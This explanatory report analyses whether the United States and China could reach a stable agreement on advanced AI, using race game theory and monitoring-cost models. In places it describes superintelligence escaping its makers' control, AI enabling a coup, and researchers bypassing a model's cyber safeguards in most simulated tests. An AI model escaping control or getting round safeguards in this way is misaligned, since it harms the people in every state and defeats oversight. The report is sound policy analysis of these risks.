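# Prospects for a stable international agreement on advanced AI among competing states

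## What a stable agreement on advanced AI means

In an international agreement on advanced AI, states accept common limits on how they and the companies on their territory develop and use the most capable AI systems. Discussion of such agreements centres on the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of these systems and whose leaders discussed AI at their summits in 2026. No world government exists to enforce an agreement between them, so it lasts only while each country has its own reasons to keep it. Those reasons can shift quickly because the technology changes within months.

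### Frontier AI and the danger to other states

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. In December 2026 these are large models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 from the American company Anthropic, that write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. A developer first trains a model by running enormous amounts of text and practice problems through a program and adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the answers are good. The developer then deploys the model by selling access to it, using it inside the company or publishing the weights for others to run. Both stages use compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity, and also the number of operations they perform. Many proposed agreements set their limits in compute because data centres are easier to find than ideas.

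A model deployed in one country can harm people in another if its makers lose control of it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, regard this as the new danger in a race between states, since earlier arms races already carried the risks of falling behind a rival and stumbling into war. They worry mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They acknowledge doubts about how quickly such a system could transform the world. But if one escaped its makers' control, national borders would not protect anyone, and a race gives developers a reason to cut short the safety work that might prevent the escape.

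AI does not need to be superintelligent to be misused. In 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that can build a working cyberattack from start to finish without human help. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, so their comparison with Anthropic's models calls for some caution. However, researchers outside Anthropic have also shown that GLM-5.3 can build working attacks. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes an October experiment in which the group used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of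 the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same model to find holes in their own systems, but the French and US governments have no say over who downloads it, and Zhipu cannot recall the copies.

An AI system that works exactly as intended can also threaten other states by giving its owner a military advantage. Some analysts fear that very advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or stop every incoming missile, and so cancel the enemy's nuclear deterrent. This would give the owner a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on other states. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat these capabilities even if a superintelligence devised them. Fearon may well be right, but a government that fears a disarming strike can act rashly in a crisis whether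 or not the strike is feasible.

It matters which of these dangers the parties have in mind, because each side gains when the other takes more care against accidents but loses when the other gains a military advantage. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds engineered pandemics and unemployment to the harms that states might want to prevent, and points out that signatories need to agree on both the limit and the reason for it. Otherwise they will not be able to agree on when the limit has achieved its purpose.

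### Regime, equilibrium and self-enforcing agreement

A regime is the set of rules, procedures and institutions that states accept for governing one subject. Suppose two households share a well that refills by twenty buckets a day, and each would like fifteen. They agree to take ten each, check the water level together every evening, and meet on Sundays to deal with complaints. In their small regime, the ten-bucket limit is a rule, the evening check is a procedure, and the Sunday meeting is an institution.

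An equilibrium is a situation in which no party gains by changing its own conduct while the others keep to theirs. Conduct here includes how a party reacts. Suppose two households share a well that refills by twenty buckets a day. Each draws ten buckets a day as long as the water level holds, but switches to fifteen the day after it finds the level too low. A household that cheats by drawing fifteen gains five buckets for one day. After that, the two households together draw thirty buckets a day, and the well runs down. Any household that cares about next month's water will therefore keep to ten. The agreement is also self-enforcing, which means that each party prefers to keep it even though nobody can compel it to.

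An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. If two households are overdrawing a shared well and each will continue whatever the other does, neither gains by holding back alone, because it would go short of water and the well would still run dry. An unrestrained AI race can be an equilibrium for the same reason, even if every state would prefer mutual restraint. The designers of an agreement therefore need to do more than show that restraint would leave every state better off. They also have the harder task of ensuring that no state has a self-interested reason to leave.

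### Three meanings of stability

A stable agreement on advanced AI may mean one that the parties keep, one that doesn't lead to a crisis or war, or one that keeps working as the technology changes. An agreement can be stable in one of these senses but not in another.

In the plainest sense, an agreement is stable if the parties comply with it. The main threat to compliance with an AI agreement is a breakout, a secret advance by a party that has agreed to restrain itself. Complying states have a limited time, called the response window, to detect a breakout and respond before it becomes decisive. When the window is long, a state gains little by cheating, because the others catch up or retaliate before it can use its advance.

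Crisis stability concerns whether states attack each other. Two governments could both comply fully with an agreement, and one could still attack the other's data centres because it feared a hidden project. AI makes such fears more likely. Rendall and colleagues observe that planes and missiles can be counted, while tests of what an AI system can do are imprecise and often wrong, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. Both could then enter a war expecting to win it. One side might also enter the confrontation weakened by a cyberattack it had not detected. An agreement can also end without fighting, if a state announces that it is leaving and the race resumes.

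Agreements on AI differ most from older treaties in their durability under technical change. Suppose one household buys an electric pump that can empty the well in a night. The rule, the evening look and the Sunday meeting remain, but a cheat can now take all the water before the neighbours next check. For AI, a common proposal is a ceiling on the compute that anyone may use to train a model. Finke notes that such a ceiling would not pause AI development, because developers would keep improving their algorithms and training data. After some years, every party might comply fully and yet own models of the kind the ceiling was meant to prevent. Outsiders can also upset the agreement, for instance if a state that never signed acquires enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit. Durability probably deserves the most attention of the three, because a technical change can shorten the response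 window, which can undermine compliance and give a government that sees it happening more reason to start a crisis.

### The states that matter

The United States is currently the leader, meaning the state with the most capable AI, and China is the follower, the state closest behind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest American models, and Moonshot AI, Zhipu and DeepSeek are among the main Chinese developers. An agreement that excluded either country would leave out a state that can build frontier AI by itself.

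A second group matters because it helps make AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading ones, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, with machines from ASML in the Netherlands and memory largely from South Korea. These places have far more influence over the supply of compute than the quality of their own models would suggest. China makes its own, less advanced AI chips, and US export controls restrict what it can buy.

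Nearly all other states are far behind in building models, though less so in using them, because anyone with enough hardware can run a downloaded Chinese model. These states have an interest in an agreement's terms because they would share the harm from an accident or misuse. A data centre on their soil could also host a project that the main parties had banned at home.

### How large the gap is

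The size of the lead affects what each side will sign, but most published measurements of it compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, with closed ones. Chinese developers commonly publish the weights of their best models, while the leading American developers keep theirs closed and sell access, so the measured gap is similar to, but not the same as, the gap between China and the United States.

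The most recent figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a composite of many tests. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. The closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, stood at 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads the United States in open-weight models by about three months.

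Open-weight models have lagged further behind on tests of cybersecurity than on tests of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's result of October 2026, in which GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests a few months earlier. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed.

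| Open-weight models measured against closed ones | Yardstick | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China), December 2026 | General index | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo (US), December 2026 | General index | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models, average from January to May 2026 | A different general index | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.3 (China), October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months | Barry |
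| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (China), July 2026 | Government cybersecurity tests | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight models, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

For someone negotiating between the two countries, the relevant date is the day a model goes on sale, not the day its weights become public. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and released the weights on 4 November. Raschka's method gives a lag of 52 days on the first date and 64 on the second. On general tests, the best Chinese model that the public could use was therefore less than two months behind when it appeared. The lag has grown since because no stronger Chinese model has followed.

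None of these figures covers models that companies have built but not released, and Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap between the best private systems matters most for a breakout, and outsiders do not know it. A short lag also does not prove that the follower could take the lead. A company can stay close behind by studying published methods and training on the answers of a rival's model, but neither helps much once there is nobody ahead to copy. Finke uses a single figure of about seven months for the American lead over China. That is at the long end of the measurements, and a range of two to seven months, depending on the task, seems to reflect the evidence better.

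### How fast AI is advancing

The value of a lead of a few months depends on the pace of progress. METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimates that over the last year the company improved its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot check all of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses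 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. If the doubling is real and spreads to other developers, a lag of 93 days represents about as much progress as a lag of six months did in 2025. A secret project that inspectors take three months to discover would likewise have made as much progress as one used to make in six, so inspections that were fast enough for an agreement in 2025 could already be too slow.

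### The questions an agreement must answer

Anyone who designs or judges an agreement on frontier AI has to work through these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Would each state rather race or hold back, given what it expects the other to do?
2. If both hold back, would that last, or would one of them gain by breaking out in secret?
3. What can a state that has fallen far behind still obtain from a rival that may do well enough without a deal?
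4. What exactly does the agreement limit, and when do the limits loosen or end?
5. How does each state check that the others comply, without giving away its own secrets?
6. What happens when it finds a violation?
7. How do the first members bring in other states and keep them?
8. Which institution, new or existing, runs the arrangement?

The answers are the criteria for judging what the United States and China agreed in 2026 and how likely a stable agreement between them is.

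## Working out whether states would rather race or hold back

When two states could each build very advanced AI, each state faces four outcomes: both hold back, both race, it races alone, or it holds back alone. Hardly anyone disputes that a state would rather both held back than both raced, and that it would least like to hold back alone. The dispute is about whether it would rather race alone than have both hold back. If it would, it has a reason to break any agreement; otherwise, it mainly needs to know what its rival will do.

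### The trust dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists give each outcome a number, called a payoff, that measures how much a state wants it. The table shows one state's payoffs, and its rival's are the same with the roles swapped.

| What the state does | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Races, in a trust dilemma | 3 | 2 |
| Races, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

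In the trust dilemma, a state does best to copy its rival. If the rival holds back, the state gets 4 by holding back and 3 by racing. If the rival races, it gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. The expected payoff is 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing, so holding back is better when p is above 2/3. A state that thinks its rival is only 60% likely to hold back will race, even though both states would be better off if neither did.

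The trust a state needs before holding back depends on what it loses by holding back when its rival races (here 2) and what it gains by holding back when its rival does too (here 1). The required trust is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and gain, so a state needs less trust when mutual restraint is much better than racing alone.

If the payoff for racing alone rises to 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p whatever p is. Even a state that is certain its rival will hold back will race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for both states to race, although both would prefer that both hold back. Reassurance is enough to save an agreement in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma the agreement has to change the payoffs, for example by making a state that cheats lose more than it gains.

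Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the usual case for racing assumes a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people.) They reject the assumption, partly because racing makes the rival more likely to race. If the rival copies whatever a state does, the state gets 4 if it holds back and 2 if it races, and it cannot get the 5 that comes from racing alone. This holds only if the rival can see the state's choice and respond in time.

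### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the most direct argument that states face a trust dilemma. They respond to proposals for an American crash programme to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project. They accept the proposals' premises that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They argue that, on the same premises, racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile.

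The first danger of racing is war. A government that understood what superintelligence meant would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. A racing state could avoid this only if its rival did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know about the project, or expected to win. But a rival that did not understand would not be racing, so there would be no need to race against it. Secrecy is unlikely to last, since even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. And if the rival expects to win, the race must be so close that neither side has time to spare for safety.

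The premises also make loss of control worse and more likely. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat its makers. A decisive lead probably requires AI to improve extremely quickly, which leaves little time to work out how to control it. Whoever commanded such a system would also have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states, which would make a coup much easier. The United States could therefore lose its democracy even if it won the race.

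Katzke and Futerman illustrate the result with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will too, so even quite poor inspections would be good enough. However, another example in their paper favours racing. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it refrains there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. To hold back, it would need to be at least 90% confident of Chinese restraint. Katzke and Futerman don't rest their conclusion on this example because it leaves out war and a coup at home. But inspections that could give 11% confidence may fall far short of giving 90%, so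 anyone designing an agreement needs to know which example is closer to what governments believe.

Whether states would rather race or hold back depends heavily on how likely they think disaster is. Suppose a safe victory is worth 5, mutual restraint 4 and a disaster 0. If racing alone ends in disaster with probability d, it is worth 5(1 − d), so a government prefers it to mutual restraint only if it puts d below 20%. A government that puts d at zero is in the prisoner's dilemma in the table, while one that puts it at 40% values racing alone at 3, as in the trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but their conclusion holds only if governments believe that the combined risk of war, loss of control and a coup is fairly high.

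States' incentives can also change as the technology advances. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each keep developing a technology until they choose to stop, and suggest that the model may also fit the United States and China. Each step raises a firm's profits but also the chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. While the percentage gain in profit exceeds the added risk, a firm carries on whatever its rival does. Once the added risk is larger, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. Two states might therefore be unable to agree today but able to later, when their systems are more dangerous, provided they recognise the danger in time.

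AI also may not give any state a decisive advantage. If it improved military power only gradually, rivals could keep up, and states would have little reason to start a war over a data centre. That would remove the most urgent reason to race, along with much of the reason to hold back. Ordinary military and commercial competition would continue, and each state would gain from better models whatever the other did. Katzke and Futerman limit their argument to the attempt to build superintelligence. They think arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because its military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart.

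The argument's weakest assumption is probably the one about what states want. A government that wants supremacy for its own sake, not just survival, may most prefer to race while others hold back, even when the risk is considerable.

Two states that recognise each other as rational may still need considerable reassurance before they hold back. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium of the trust dilemma, and a rational state that expects its rival to race will race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which players race however large the shared catastrophe is. The catastrophe would harm a state just as much if it had held back as if it had raced, so the prospect of it does not deter a state that expects its rival to race anyway.

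### How much safety survives a race

A racing state still chooses how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the standard model of this choice. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e is the enmity between teams, which ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

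Suppose that all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the follower must choose a safety level at least Δ below the leader's. Winning this way is worth at most s − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth (1 − e)s, where s is the leader's safety level and e is the enmity between the two. The follower therefore stops trying to overtake once s falls to Δ/e, and the leader chooses exactly that level, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so the race ends in disaster 70% of the time. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6.

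Disaster is less likely when μ is larger, because capability then matters more relative to cutting corners. Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, enmity is 1 and μ is 2. Two teams take full care, but with five teams the chance of disaster is 60%.

The surprising result concerns information. Take two teams with the same enmity and μ:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
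|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | 0 |
| Only their own capability | 1/3 |
| Both capabilities | 5/12 |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it is weak, so the winner cuts corners only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, even two strong teams cut corners if their capabilities are close. But when enmity and μ are both low, public knowledge is safer than private, which reverses the order of the last two rows.

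In this model the higher score always wins, so luck in research plays no role. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption for a race between two states. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a 0.1 lead wins about 52% of the time when m is 1 and about 65% when m is 6. As m grows without limit, the state with the higher score always wins, as in the older model.

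More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. A race in which no state knows any capabilities, even its own, is at least as safe as one in which each state knows only its own. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find that letting states know each other's capabilities as well adds risk only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in their main example. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close drastically reduce safety. In less decisive races, the first effect is larger. They also find that races are more dangerous when the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, because each state then relies partly on the other's caution.

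The paper's historical cases make the mechanism easier to picture. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable public information would probably have slowed that race. The launch of the Sputnik satellite had the opposite effect because it publicly proved that the contest was close, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa's case is less convincing. It built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race, and the paper classes it as a state close behind a capable leader, which seems odd when its adversaries included the superpowers. There are only four cases, all hand-picked,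 so they illustrate the model but do not test it.

These results suggest that openness about AI may not always help. The best Chinese model was less than two months behind on general tests when it went on sale in October, so sharing test results would show both governments how close they are. If they also believe that a small lead decides everything, they may take less care. An agreement could avoid part of this problem if its reports showed whether each state had kept to the limit without revealing how capable its models are.

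Fudenberg and Koh find that better information can also backfire when states have a middling level of trust, because quicker detection can tempt each state to wait for the other to stop first. If detection becomes quicker still, stopping early becomes attractive again. Partial transparency may therefore be worse than either very little or a lot.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and feared that a dictatorship could use it to make its rule permanent. As Rendall and colleagues summarise the argument, the United States should therefore compete fiercely for a healthy lead. It could then use part of that lead to take extra time on safety, and oversee an international safety regime from a position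 of strength.

The formal models give this argument some support. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes more care when its lead is bigger. History also supports doubts that restraint is possible. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) looked for a clear case in which major powers had agreed to hold back a powerful weapon technology without having a substitute, and found none. Anyone who proposes such an agreement for AI therefore has to explain why AI would be different.

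Anthropic makes a milder version of the case. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) quotes its call in May for policies to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China, chiefly through tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models. The company, which would itself profit from such controls, expects them to give the United States about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector. The present lead is far shorter than 12-24 months, so the United States does not yet have the safety margin that Aschenbrenner wanted to use.

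The US government largely talks about AI as a race. According to Ferguson, the White House refers to a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance" in its legislative framework of March 2026 and asks Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. In May President Trump postponed an order on reviewing new models, saying that the United States was leading China and that nothing should get in the way. In the version signed in June, the government asks some companies to submit powerful models for a voluntary review 30 days before release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that failing to win in AI would mean "game over", citing the danger of engineered diseases. From these statements, the government seems to prefer racing while others hold back to mutual restraint, and to think it can manage the risks.

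### The case against racing, and whether China is in the race

Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on too many things going right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war, and then either accept American terms or be defeated with acceptable losses. Washington would also have to want a safety regime once it had won, and they see little sign of that in the current administration.

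The first of the three dangers they see in a race is being overtaken, since at most one state can win and it may not be the one that started the race. Espionage could also wipe out a lead. In a model like that of Armstrong and colleagues, a state gains no safety by racing if its rival speeds up by the same amount, because its lead does not change.

They worry that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A state that was falling behind might hand nuclear launch decisions to AI, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating them. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because so many advanced chips come from there. However, they are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that states would attack a rival's project to stop it. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack may not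 work, and it is hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. The danger of an attack would grow if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. Their doubt seems the more realistic reading of how governments have behaved so far, and it weakens one reason to think that states are in a trust dilemma.

Rendall and colleagues are most concerned about loss of control. A race cuts into safety research, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such opinions are weak evidence about the risk, but they make it hard to justify a policy that treats it as zero.

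The dangers of racing don't show that holding back is safe, because if China is racing anyway, American restraint leads to the worst outcome in the table. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and they say China's public statements and behavior don't clearly suggest that it wants to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. They add that the United States has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls and allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

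Chinese companies tend to publish their best models, which also suggests that China is not seeking a decisive lead, since a state seeking one would hardly give its work to its rival. But this evidence is limited, because a well-hidden project would leave few public signs, and a follower gives up less by publishing than a leader would. China may also be holding back only because it lacks chips. Ferguson argues that American talk of dominance gives Beijing rational grounds for insecurity, and cites a call by China's head of state security for more research into the risks of frontier technologies and special protection of strategic assets. That call seems to reflect fear of falling behind more than confidence in winning, but such fear can also lead a state to race.

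### Signs that tell the two games apart

The best evidence of whether a state would rather race or hold back is what it does when it believes its rival is holding back. Seeing two states race does not settle the question, because mutual racing is an equilibrium both for states that would race whatever their rival did and for states that would hold back if their rival did. Both kinds of state also prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, so either could say that a joint pause would be good. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so." That question is closer to the right one, but his answer did not commit him to anything.

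| What to observe | Suggests a trust dilemma | Suggests a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a rival's visible slowdown | Slows down too | Uses the opening to get further ahead |
| Rules for its own companies | Binding safety limits, even at some cost in speed | Voluntary rules that give way to speed |
| Officials' estimates of disaster | High enough to outweigh the prize | Low, or absent from decisions |
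| Stated aim | Not being dominated | Dominance |
| Demands in negotiations | Proof that the rival is complying | Limits that mainly bind the rival |

By these signs, the US government in 2026 looks more like a player in a prisoner's dilemma, given its stated aim and voluntary rules. But its chip sales are hard to reconcile with a belief that the winner takes everything, and its view of the risk could change after a serious accident. China's preferences are harder to judge, because it may be holding back by choice or because it lacks chips. A large increase in its chip supply would help show which. If China then kept publishing its best models and did not concentrate its compute in a secret project, the case that it prefers mutual restraint would be considerably stronger.

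## Testing whether mutual restraint would last

In a prisoner's dilemma, two states will hold back only if they would lose more by cheating than they would gain, so each needs a way to catch the other in time. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much monitoring this takes and whether the states would be willing to pay for it. Gan considers a 36-month pause, starting when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research, in which a leader and a follower stop making their AI more capable but continue their safety research. In the main example, the states' reason to keep the agreement lasts less than 19 months, even though neither has cheated and the gap between their systems has not changed.

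### What a state gains by breaking out

Each state has these payoffs, before it pays for any monitoring:

| What the state does | Rival holds back | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan builds the numbers from what a state wants and what it risks. Survival is worth 1, and strategic control over the future is worth 4. A state gets all the control if it alone advances, none if only its rival does, and half otherwise. A catastrophe destroys both values. Its probability is 10% if neither state advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are then:

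- both hold back: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- the state breaks out and its rival does not respond: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- the state waits while its rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Without monitoring, a state does better by advancing, whether its rival advances or holds back. Both therefore advance, and each gets a payoff of 1.0, which is 1.5 less than under mutual restraint. So monitoring that ensured mutual restraint would be worth at most 1.5 to each state.

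### How much monitoring the states need and can afford

Let m be the rate at which inspectors would find a secret project, in findings a month, and let w be the response window in months. If findings come at random but at a steady average rate, the project stays hidden for the whole window with probability e^(−mw), and the cheating state gets 3.2. If the inspectors find it in time, the rival restarts its own development and the cheat is back in a race worth 1.0. Breaking out therefore does not pay as long as

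3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides leaves 2.2e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5, so mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Gan uses this number to measure how tempting a breakout is. The states need 0.383/12 = 0.0319 findings a month if the window is 12 months, and twice as many if it is six months.

Monitoring at a rate of m findings a month costs each state 27m. Neither state will pay more than 1.5, so m can be at most 1.5/27 = 0.0556. At any higher rate, a state would rather refuse the agreement and race. This maximum rate is just enough to deter a breakout when the window is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the states could still deter a breakout, but only by spending more on monitoring than the agreement is worth to them.

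The required monitoring is light. At 0.0319 findings a month, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret project, and would find it within the 12-month window only 32% of the time. This is enough to deter cheating because a successful breakout adds only 0.7 to what a complying state already gets, while a state that is caught loses 1.5. The result agrees with a general rule from inspection theory, that a rational party cheats only if its chance of being caught is below gain/(gain + penalty), which here is 0.7/2.2, or 32%. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) applies the same rule to the search for hidden data centres.

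However, a state that did break out under such light monitoring would succeed 68% of the time. This deterrence works only on a government that weighs its gains and losses roughly as Gan assumes. A government that wanted supremacy more, or that underestimated the inspectors, could break out anyway and would probably succeed. The states also couldn't afford much more protection in this example. If they spent their entire gain of 1.5 on monitoring, a breakout at the start of the pause would still succeed 51% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would cost each of them about 6.7.

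Parshall aims much higher, at a 95% chance of finding a secret training project within two years, and would raise the target further for an evader who expects great benefits from a frontier model. A 95% chance of detection in time would deter a state even if its gain from cheating were almost 19 times the penalty. But the time limit matters as much as the probability, because if the rate of detection is steady, the chance of finding the project is about 78% within one year and 53% within six months.

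### Why the response window shrinks

Gan's follower is six months behind the leader, yet it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. It advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap narrows. Suppose that its own research closes a fixed amount a of the gap each month, while copying closes a fixed share δ of whatever gap G remains. It then catches up in

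(1/δ) ln(1 + u) months, where u = δG/a.

If the follower had been keeping pace until the leader stopped, it takes (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u times its lag to catch up, where u is the ratio of its progress from copying to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If u is 3.9, a six-month lag takes 12 months to close. In the full model, where research also speeds up as AI improves, copying initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

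During the pause, both states keep building data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that a state needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast, so its research capacity doubles every year. A follower that breaks out after a year has as far to go as one that breaks out on the first day, but it can do research twice as fast. It therefore catches up faster, leaving the complying leader less time to respond.

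| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter it | Cost to each state | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so both states still narrowly prefer the agreement at month 18. The catch-up time reaches the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. By month 24, each state would have to spend 1.80 to protect a gain of 1.5, so both would rather race. For the agreement to last until then, monitoring would have to become about 17% cheaper. A five-year pause, such as the one in Plan A, a proposed American-Chinese agreement, would need much larger improvements.

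Inspections that are quick enough at the start of an agreement can become too slow later, because the follower needs less time after a breakout to overtake the leader. Suppose the states agree that inspectors must find a breakout within a year. If the follower breaks out at month 12 and the inspectors find the project ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found it. An agreement needs either a detection deadline that gets shorter over time or an end date that comes before inspections become too slow.

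### What makes an agreement last longer

Gan recalculates the date under different assumptions. The table gives the response time the agreement needs, the time the states have at the start, and the last month in which both would still want to keep the agreement.

| Change from the main example | Time needed (months) | Time available at the start (months) | Agreement can last until month |
|---|---|---|---|
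| None | 6.89 | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 12.0 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | 12.0 | Never starts |
| A state takes one month to restart | 7.89 | 12.0 | 14.8 |
| A state takes two months to restart | 8.89 | 12.0 | 10.9 |
| Copying supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress, not 81% | 6.89 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | 6.89 | 4.4 | Never starts |
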